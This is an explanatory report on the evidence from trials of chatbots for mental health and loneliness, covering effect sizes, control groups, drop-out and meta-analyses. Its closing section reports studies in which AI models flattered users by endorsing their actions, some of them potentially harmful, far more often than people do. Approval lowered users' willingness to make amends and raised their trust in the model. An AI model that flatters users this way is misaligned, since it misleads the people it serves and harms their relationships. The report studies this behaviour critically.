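$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2 + s_C^2}{2}}$$

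Here $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_C$ are the averages in the treatment and control groups, and $s_T$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations in those groups. This version of $s$ is for groups of about equal size.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a study in which some participants had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points in the chatbot group (standard deviation 10.71) and 7.26 points in the control group (8.81). The difference is 2.58 points and $s$ is about 9.8, so $d$ is −0.26, which is negative because distress fell further in the chatbot group. Without a control group, the estimated effect would have been the whole 9.84 points, nearly four times as large.

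By Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With an effect of 0.26, the groups overlap a great deal. If the changes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user improves more than a randomly chosen control participant about 57% of the time.

The chatbot group was already half a point less distressed at the start, so comparing final distress scores instead of changes would give a larger difference, with a $d$ of about −0.31. Researchers therefore compare changes, or adjust statistically for each person's starting score.

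A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect. For a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly $21/d^2$ people, or about 230 for an effect of 0.3 and 2,100 for an effect of 0.1. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) chose 0.30 as the smallest effect they cared about and aimed for 380 people per group, because testing many outcomes requires a stricter significance threshold for each. A null result from a trial of that size does not rule out an effect of 0.1.

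### One trial from start to finish

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and wellbeing, gave some personal details and chose to focus on health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

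In eight of the groups, participants discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three variations in the model's instructions: detailed or minimal safety guidance, specific or general advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal details. The ninth group, of about 256 people, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires immediately afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed any advice.

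The questionnaires included the PANAS, WHO-5, PHQ-2 and GAD-2, along with others on sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questions into one wellbeing score, because testing each questionnaire separately would have created many chances for a false positive. They gave more weight to questions whose answers tended to rise and fall with the rest. They calculated the weights from the first round of answers and kept them fixed, so the score meant the same thing each time. The score accounts for only 27.3% of the variation in people's answers, so an effect limited to sleep, for example, could easily go undetected.

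Just after the conversation, the change in wellbeing was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). A score of this kind normally has a standard deviation of about 1, so even the first difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Assuming WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that difference would be about 2 points, below the 10 that count as clinically relevant.

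The trial could detect differences this small because it measured everyone beforehand. Comparing people with their own earlier scores adds precision, just as comparing chatbots on the same questions does. If scores vary equally at both times, the standard deviation of people's changes is

$$s_{\text{change}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $r$ is the correlation between the first score and the later one. In this trial $r$ was at least 0.89, so changes varied less than half as much as scores did. Comparing final scores alone would have needed more than four times as many people for the same precision. It also means that one result can produce two quite different effect sizes. Divided by the standard deviation of the changes instead of the scores, −0.09 becomes about −0.19, so a reader comparing trials needs to check which one the researchers used.

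The −0.09 difference between the groups could mean that personal advice lowered wellbeing or that the hobby conversation raised it. Luettgau and colleagues write in their summary that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but in their discussion they also credit the hobby conversation with a temporary boost. The immediate result is also hard to interpret because several of the questionnaires normally cover the past two weeks. A twenty-minute conversation can affect how people feel when they answer a question about last week's sleep, even though it can't change how they slept.

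### Why the hobby group matters

About three quarters of the people in the advice groups reported following the advice. Well over half of the hobby group did too, because GPT-4o also makes suggestions about hobbies. The second and third rows of the table compare people who followed the advice with people in the same group who didn't.

| | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
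| Followers' extra rating for "made you feel better" (5-point scale) | +1.00 | +0.98 |
| Followers' extra gain in wellbeing at follow-up | +0.11 | +0.17 |

In the first column, most people took the chatbot's advice, those who did said it helped, and their wellbeing improved more than that of people who ignored it. These results alone would make the chatbot look successful, but the second column shows the same pattern for advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some people tend to report both. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because participants were randomly assigned a conversation but chose whether to follow the advice.

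The measured benefit of personalised advice also depends on what it is compared with. When GPT-4o had access to people's personal details, their wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice (interval 0.01 to 0.08). A company could truthfully advertise that personalising advice improves wellbeing. But compared with a chat about hobbies, the estimated benefit of personalised advice was almost exactly zero (interval −0.06 to 0.06).

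The hobby group is a limited comparison because its members also spent 20 minutes with GPT-4o. If a friendly conversation on any subject does people good, both groups would benefit and the difference between them would still be zero. The trial therefore tests advice about personal problems only against other conversation with the same chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues report that wellbeing was roughly back at its starting level by follow-up, which makes a large lasting benefit from either conversation unlikely. A tenth group that had no conversation would have tested directly for such a benefit.

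### Counting the people who got worse

An average can hide serious harm. If 90 users each gain one point on a wellbeing scale and ten each lose nine, the average change is zero. Luettgau and colleagues therefore also counted the individuals whose scores worsened on the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. They recorded who had moved from below 3 to 3 or more by the follow-up, and who had risen by at least two points.

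By these measures, about 6 to 8% of participants in each group had deteriorated. The rates were similar in all nine groups, including the one that talked about hobbies, so personal advice probably didn't cause most of these cases. People's symptoms rise and fall over a few weeks anyway. Without a control group, readers could have concluded that talking to a chatbot had made these participants depressed or anxious.

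The two counts include different people. Someone whose score rises from 2 to 3 crosses the cut-off because of a one-step change in one answer, while someone whose score rises from 3 to 6 gets much worse without crossing it. The OECD warns that thresholds create "artificial data cliffs" and advises checking them against the whole distribution of scores.

These counts are much less precise than the averages. In a group of 256 people, 7% is only 18 people. The comparison between the hobby group and all the advice groups combined has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 9%, which would matter a great deal for a product with millions of users.

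### Expectations and weak comparators

People who expect a chatbot to help may feel better for that reason, or report feeling better because they think the researchers want to hear it. Participants can usually tell whether they got the chatbot, so trials can't easily hide which group they are in, as drug trials do with placebo pills. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, argue that a chatbot's apparent empathy may strengthen such expectations. They add that trials often compare an engaging chatbot with something much duller, such as a page of educational text. This comparison tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the chatbot group also gets more attention and has more reason to expect improvement.

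A better control is another chatbot that looks the same and takes as much of the person's time but lacks the ingredient under test. The hobby conversation comes close, though people discussing a personal problem may still have expected more help. Researchers can also ask participants beforehand how much they expect to benefit and check whether the groups differ. However, if the control contains part of what makes the treatment work, the trial will underestimate the effect. Druart and colleagues are planning a review of the controls used in chatbot trials, including whether the type of control is related to the results.

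A waiting list is a weaker control group because its members know they won't get the product until the trial ends, but it does account for changes that would have happened anyway. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, with 486 American students and a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which appears to cover the same trial, reports that loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. Students probably get less lonely as they settle in, even without an app.

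Before-and-after studies have another problem when they recruit people who have just sought help. Many people download a mental-health app during an unusually bad week, and the next month is likely to be better whether or not the app helps. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) examined changes within users of the mental-health chatbot Ash over their first four weeks, so regression to the mean could affect its results. Most of its authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Studies without a control group are common in the field. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) reviewed eight studies of chatbots for cancer patients and carers. One had a control group,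 two compared people before and after, and five had no comparison.

A control group is also useful when every participant gets a chatbot. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants used a personalised chatbot and others an ordinary one. Several of the changes in how people saw the AI came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the comparison group, the researchers could have attributed these changes to personalisation.

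### How long to wait, and who is left to ask

The initial difference in the advice trial disappeared within three weeks, so a study that stopped after the conversation would have reported only a temporary effect. Effects can also take time to appear. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial in which people temporarily stopped using AI, the groups did not differ significantly in their sense of competence and autonomy when the intervention ended, but they did two weeks later. A short follow-up can therefore make an effect look too large or too small. Researchers can measure people several times and decide in advance which date will provide the main result, so that they can't pick the most favorable one afterward.

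One 20-minute conversation, or even two to three weeks, is a short time in which to study a habit that may last years. But the longer researchers wait to follow up, the more participants they lose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and about a year later got responses from 439 of them (37.1%). The results would look too good if people whose lives had got worse were less likely to answer, and too bad if satisfied users lost interest in the survey.

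When many people don't return for follow-up, the rate of deterioration can be very uncertain. Suppose 7% of those who return have deteriorated. If 5% of participants are missing, as in the advice trial, the true rate is between about 7% (if none of the missing people deteriorated) and 12% (if all of them did). If 63% are missing, it is between about 3% and 65%. The Character.AI study used a statistical correction based on estimates of how likely different kinds of people were to return, but any such correction relies on assumptions about people who gave no answers.

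It is better to reduce drop-out in the first place. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the follow-up. They also checked that drop-out was similar in every group, because a treatment can look better than it is if the people it doesn't help leave. Similar rates make this bias less likely but don't rule it out, since different kinds of people could have left each group. Researchers should also follow up participants who stop using the product. In the Character.AI study, 108 of those who returned had given up chatbots, and the main analysis included them with their use counted as zero.

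The 75.6% figure for following advice is based on what people said two to three weeks later. They may have misremembered, or claimed to have acted because it sounded better, and either would probably make the figure too high. The 16-point gap between the advice and hobby groups is more trustworthy than the percentage, because equal exaggeration in both groups would largely cancel out. The exaggeration wouldn't cancel out if people felt more embarrassed about ignoring advice on their health than on their gardening.

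Researchers can check some of these reports against records. In the AI deactivation trial, they asked people about their ChatGPT use and also collected data on their messages, sessions and minutes, and the results were in the same direction. A clinic's appointment record would show whether the woman with the swollen calf went. No such record exists of whether someone had a difficult conversation with a friend, although researchers could ask the friend.

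The people at greatest risk may never enter a trial. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single conversation with members of the general public for their trial, partly for ethical and safety reasons. A separate model checked GPT-4o's replies and replaced any it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore tested a safer system than GPT-4o on its own, mostly on people who were not in crisis. Its finding of no lasting harm may not hold for someone who talks to a chatbot all night while suicidal. Druart and colleagues cite an OpenAI announcement from October 2025 that 1.2 million users a week disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, though elsewhere in the paper they give this as a monthly figure.

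A general sample is also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the 2,046 people in the advice groups had suffered a serious harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 680 at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 100 million users, that would be nearly 150,000 people. Researchers can learn more by recruiting people who already have symptoms, with stopping rules set in advance and clinicians monitoring participants' scores. These participants need their own control group because people who start with high symptom scores tend to improve even without help, and that improvement could hide harm to some of them.

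## What trials have found about chatbots and wellbeing

People usually report feeling better just after they talk to a chatbot, but it is harder to say whether they are still better off after weeks of use. Trials have found benefits for some people, mostly those with symptoms of depression, but several trials that gave the control group something else to do found no advantage for the chatbot. Most trials lasted between one session and a few weeks, and many of the chatbots ran on models that are now more than two years old.

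### Fifteen minutes of talking or writing

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries. Both groups drew on the same twelve topics, ranging from gratitude to depression and hurt feelings. Chatbot users had three conversations of about five minutes each on randomly chosen topics, while journal writers spent about a minute on each of the twelve. After each conversation or entry, people rated their current happiness from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

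Chatbot users were happier on nine of the twelve topics, with an overall difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The difference was largest for the most negative topics, growing by about 1.4 points with each step down the ranking from gratitude to hurt feelings.

Heffner and colleagues think the chatbot's tone explains much of this. A language model scored the tone of each message from 0 to 10, and the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. When the topic was negative, users' own messages also became more positive as the conversation went on. The researchers used these shifts to predict happiness:

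$$\text{Happiness} \sim \sum_i \beta_i \cdot sPE_i$$

Each $sPE_i$ (sentiment prediction error) is the difference between the tone of a user's message and the expected tone, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that message. The expected tone is neutral (5) for the first message, and the tone of the first message for all later ones. Someone who opens at 2 and finishes at 6 has an error of −3 at the start and +4 at the end, so the formula predicts she will be happier than someone who opens at 2 and stays there. This doesn't show that the chatbot's cheerfulness lifted her mood, because people whose mood recovers for any reason will probably write more cheerful messages.

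The two groups wrote very similar opening messages, before the chatbot replied, so they were probably alike to begin with. But journal writers rated their happiness about one minute after they started thinking about a painful memory, while chatbot users did so after about five minutes. Part of the chatbot's advantage may come from the extra time to recover.

### One session with Amanda

A comparison is fairer when both groups spend the same amount of time on the same problem. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this in July 2024 with 258 people who wanted help with a problem in their romantic relationship. The researchers excluded anyone who reported recent suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. They randomly assigned 130 people to Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act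 as a relationship therapist and give no advice for at least the first ten exchanges. The other 128 described a recent disagreement in writing, then reconsidered it from the viewpoint of a neutral third party. Each task took 15 to 30 minutes.

Thirteen of 14 measures improved in both groups, including relationship satisfaction and individual wellbeing, and the gains lasted or grew over the next two weeks. The groups did not differ significantly on most measures, although Vowels and colleagues had predicted that Amanda would do better. Just after the session, Amanda's users reported less of a pattern in which their partner makes demands and they withdraw. The writers were less distressed about their problem overall.

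Users gave the chatbot Amanda 4.19 out of 5 for usability and 4.75 out of 6 for working alliance, the sense that client and therapist are working together towards the same goals. A writing exercise did about as well as Amanda, but a developer with only these ratings would have had good reason to be pleased.

Vowels and colleagues conclude that both methods work, but the trial had no group that did neither, and people who join a study because of a quarrel may well feel better about it two weeks later anyway. The trial also doesn't show that the methods are equally good. By the rule of thumb given earlier, groups of this size have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4, so the trial could have missed a smaller advantage for Amanda or for writing.

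### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to GPT-4o every day for 28 days and asked them to spend at least five minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal topics. Personal topics included what the user was most grateful for, and non-personal topics included how historical events shaped modern technology.

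Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life). Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. All nine groups used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

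The table gives the study's regression coefficients. A minus sign means a lower score than in the comparison group, or a lower score among people who used the chatbot more.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text (randomised) | Engaging voice vs text (randomised) | Personal vs open-ended topics (randomised) | More minutes a day (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
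| Time with people | None reported | +0.03, not significant | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The effects of voice and topic are tiny, whether the coefficients are points on the questionnaire or standard deviations. They are also less certain than results from random assignment usually are, because the analysis holds daily minutes constant, and people chose how long to talk. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. A text user who talks for ten minutes a day may therefore be more unusual in their attachment to the chatbot than a voice user who does the same, but the analysis treats them as comparable. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of minutes, would avoid this problem.

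People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Heavy use may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk, averaging anywhere from one minute to nearly 28 minutes a day. For example, a man whose partner moves out in the second week might get lonelier, avoid his friends and start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every evening. In the data, he would look like someone made lonely by heavy use, even though he became lonelier before he started using it heavily.

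Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for later events, such as a breakup in week two, that could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, so the starting scores already included any harm from that week. Heavy use may still cause loneliness, and researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for 30.

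*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, found that people who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing later on. These users had also chosen how much to use chatbots, so the study can't establish that chatbot use lowered their wellbeing.

### Weeks with a companion, or without AI

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a larger effect on their relationships, but the trial did not randomize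 how humanlike it seemed, so this link may not be causal.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the first group became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

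This seems to contradict earlier experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as a human stranger. According to the review, the UBC students who texted each other had met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Students may also hope to see a classmate again, which could matter more over two weeks than in a single conversation.

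*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports the largest trial of 2026 in this area. Between May and July, researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person. The researchers detected no effect on mood or general wellbeing.

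Most of these participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people wrote that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. AI may therefore reduce contact with others simply by answering questions that people would otherwise ask each other.

Participants who spent more minutes a day on ChatGPT before the trial benefited no more from stopping than lighter users did. If the correlation that Fang and colleagues found arose because each extra minute made people lonelier, heavy users should have gained the most. Participants with older accounts did gain more, which might mean the effect builds up over months.

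This result may be biased because participants knew which group they were in. They had also all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may not have signed up. By the end of the ban, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar when the researchers corrected for this.

### Flourish and Therabot

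The Flourish app combines an AI chatbot called Sunnie with exercises such as journaling, nature walks and complimenting someone. A six-week trial of the app at three American institutions in autumn 2024 included 486 students and used a waiting list as the control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports that students with the app had more positive feelings than the control group, with an effect size of 0.23 at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships) declined in the control group but held steady among students with the app. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

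On six of about a dozen main outcomes, the groups diverged significantly over time, with p-values between .02 and .05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app did nothing. If the app had no effect, twelve outcomes would produce fewer than one such result on average, so chance alone is unlikely to produce six. But each result alone is weak evidence, and a chance difference on one questionnaire can easily appear on related ones too.

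Two of the six authors work for Flourish Science, the company that makes the app, and sit on its board. A third advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three led recruitment and data collection and declared no conflicts of interest.

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, is meant for people with clinical problems. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. The adults had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly and that people trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional. Dartmouth researchers were testing their own university's product, so an independent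 team should repeat the trial.

Staff also stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Because the trial tested Therabot under human supervision, a company that released it without supervision would be offering something the trial did not test.

### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one estimate. Two from 2026 cover chatbots for depression and anxiety:

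| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* | 39, any chatbot | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* | 29, people with symptoms | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Positive numbers here mean fewer symptoms than in the control group. The chatbots in the smaller meta-analysis offered cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

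Most of the gap between Gong and colleagues' figure for depression and Sohn and colleagues' much smaller one may come from how they were calculated. Gong and colleagues used changes in people's scores and the standard deviation of those changes, while Sohn and colleagues used scores at the end of treatment. Where a trial didn't report the figures they needed, Gong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.85 between people's first and later depression scores. By the formula given earlier, that makes the standard deviation of changes 0.55 times that of scores. Gong and colleagues' depression figure, which is also 0.55, then becomes about 0.30 in Sohn and colleagues' units. The conversion is rough, because some trials supplied their own figures, but it suggests that the two meta-analyses largely agree.

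The effect on depression was larger among people with more severe symptoms. Sohn and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 among people with milder symptoms and a statistically non-significant 0.07 among people recruited without regard to symptoms. This may be because people with few symptoms have little room to improve, which may also be why Flourish, which ordinary students used, had no detectable effect on depression. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern, but this is less likely because it should happen equally in the control group.

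The evidence behind these averages is poor. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, often because people who knew they had used a chatbot rated their own symptoms. They also found signs that small trials with disappointing results on depression had gone unpublished. Most of the chatbots gave prewritten replies, and only eight trials used generative AI, which writes new ones. The pooled effect of those eight trials was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were so few.

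Results also varied a great deal between trials. Gong and colleagues calculate that a new trial like the ones they reviewed could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit for depression (1.23) to a slight harm (−0.13).

### Whether benefits fade

Gong and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.55 when treatment ended and 0.32 at later follow-ups. These figures are in different units because scores taken further apart are less closely correlated, and they assumed a correlation of 0.73 for follow-ups. Converted to the same units, the effect falls from about 0.30 to 0.24, a drop of about one fifth instead of two fifths. Only nine trials had usable follow-up data on depression, compared with 27 at the end of treatment, so even this smaller drop may be due to which trials followed people up.

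There is no clear sign that benefits fade while people keep using a chatbot. In the Flourish trial, the effect on positive feelings grew between weeks 4 and 6. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely Chinese students who were less lonely after one, three and five months with Replika. Guingrich and Graziano found no such effect after three weeks, but they had not selected participants for loneliness.

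However, most people don't use these products for long. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed 348 people who had started using Clare, a mental-health chatbot, between November 2023 and April 2024. At four weeks, only 53 were still using it and answered the questionnaires, and at eight weeks only 21 were. If a chatbot needs two months to help, very few of Clare's users would have benefited.

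### Whether stronger comparators shrink the effect

Studies without a control group can show large improvements. In one such study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI to 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, about three times the pooled effect that Sohn and colleagues found in controlled trials. However, 57% of participants were in a group whose symptoms did not respond.

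Several of the controlled trials measured loneliness, which makes it possible to compare them by what the control group did:

| Trial | AI system | Compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Flourish | Waiting list | Fell further with the app |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | No significant difference |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | No difference |
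| UBC | Supportive chatbot | Texting a fellow student | Fell only with the student |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | ChatGPT and other assistants | Two weeks without AI | Fell further without AI |

In this small set of trials, AI looks worse when the alternative is better, but the meta-analyses don't confirm the pattern. For depression, Gong and colleagues found a slightly larger effect in trials with an active control group (0.60) than in those with a passive one, such as a waiting list (0.49). For anxiety, the effect was smaller with an active control (0.18) than with a passive one (0.28). Neither difference was statistically significant, and Sohn and colleagues also found no significant difference by type of control.

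One reason may be that the "active" category is too broad. Gong and colleagues include other treatments, placebo activities and patients' usual care, which in some places may amount to very little. The trials with active controls also recruited different people and tested different chatbots from those with passive controls. A single trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a good alternative or a waiting list would give a clearer answer.

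### Purpose-built and general chatbots

The trials with the clearest benefits, Flourish and Therabot, tested products designed for mental health, while the trials of Replika and of everyday ChatGPT use found little or no benefit. Design may not explain the difference, because the Flourish and Therabot trials also used waiting-list controls, and Therabot's participants had clinical problems, which left them more room to improve.

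In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people, between November 2024 and February 2025, to ChatMind (an app based on solution-focused therapy), ordinary ChatGPT (running mostly on GPT-4o) or no chatbot. Both chatbot groups were to have nine conversations over three weeks. Among the 147 people analysed, depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

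The groups had only 43 to 60 people each, so a moderate difference between the chatbots could have gone undetected. A second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either chatbot. More people finished all nine conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). ChatMind might help more per conversation but lose that advantage because more people stop using it, or its therapy design might add nothing.

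A smaller pilot found the opposite for persistence. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 45 students a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a general chatbot or a web page. Over 30 days, participants kept to the programme in 71% of weeks with the purpose-built chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. Students' messages also became more positive in tone with the purpose-built chatbot than with the general one. The pilot provides little evidence about wellbeing, because each group had only about 15 students and message tone is an indirect measure of how they felt.

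Even a trial that clearly favoured a purpose-built product would not show which part of it had helped. Flourish encourages users to talk to friends and go for walks, and either could make a student less lonely without any AI. To find out what Sunnie adds, the researchers would need to give another group the same exercises in an app with no chatbot.

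## Where user preference and user benefit diverge

Users gave the relationship chatbot Amanda high marks, although a writing exercise helped people about as much. Researchers need ratings and outcomes from the same participants to tell whether the better-liked of two systems also helps more. Studies that collected both have found that people prefer chatbots that take their side or act like a friend. The studies found no lasting benefit from these qualities, and some signs of harm.

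### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse users' actions, then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people. It focused on sycophancy towards the user as a person, which can occur even when a model contradicts what the user wrote. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model flatters the user while disagreeing with them.

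Their measure is the action endorsement rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{replies that explicitly endorse the action}}{\text{replies that explicitly endorse it} + \text{replies that explicitly do not}}$$

In the October 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the LLM judge. Checks against human annotators showed that it could reliably tell endorsement from objection, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality, so the rate excludes replies that take no explicit position.

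The endorsement rate excludes replies that take no clear position, which are most of them. For a typical model, the rate is based on only 885 replies to 3,027 requests for general advice. Models endorsed the user about 87% of the time by this measure, 48 points more than the 39% for people who answered the same requests. Out of 100 replies from a typical model, roughly 25 would approve, 4 would object and 71 would take no clear position. Cheng and colleagues report that counting the unclear replies in other ways gave the same pattern.

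They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models had to give a verdict without an explanation, and on average they sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so this figure shows that the models often disagreed with the community, but not that they lean towards the user. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

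The paper's main claim is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". That figure appears to be the average of three differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. The general advice requests provide the best evidence that AI leans toward affirming users, because they come with human answers that could have either affirmed the user or not. The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may score differently.

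### What approval did to people in a quarrel

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum where the community had blamed the poster. The researchers randomly assigned them to read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version GPT-4o had rewritten to follow the community's criticism. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

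In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. This version dates from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive sycophancy.

Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends (by apologising, putting things right or changing their behaviour) and what they thought of the reply. The table shows how many points higher or lower their ratings were after approval than after disapproval. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

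| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

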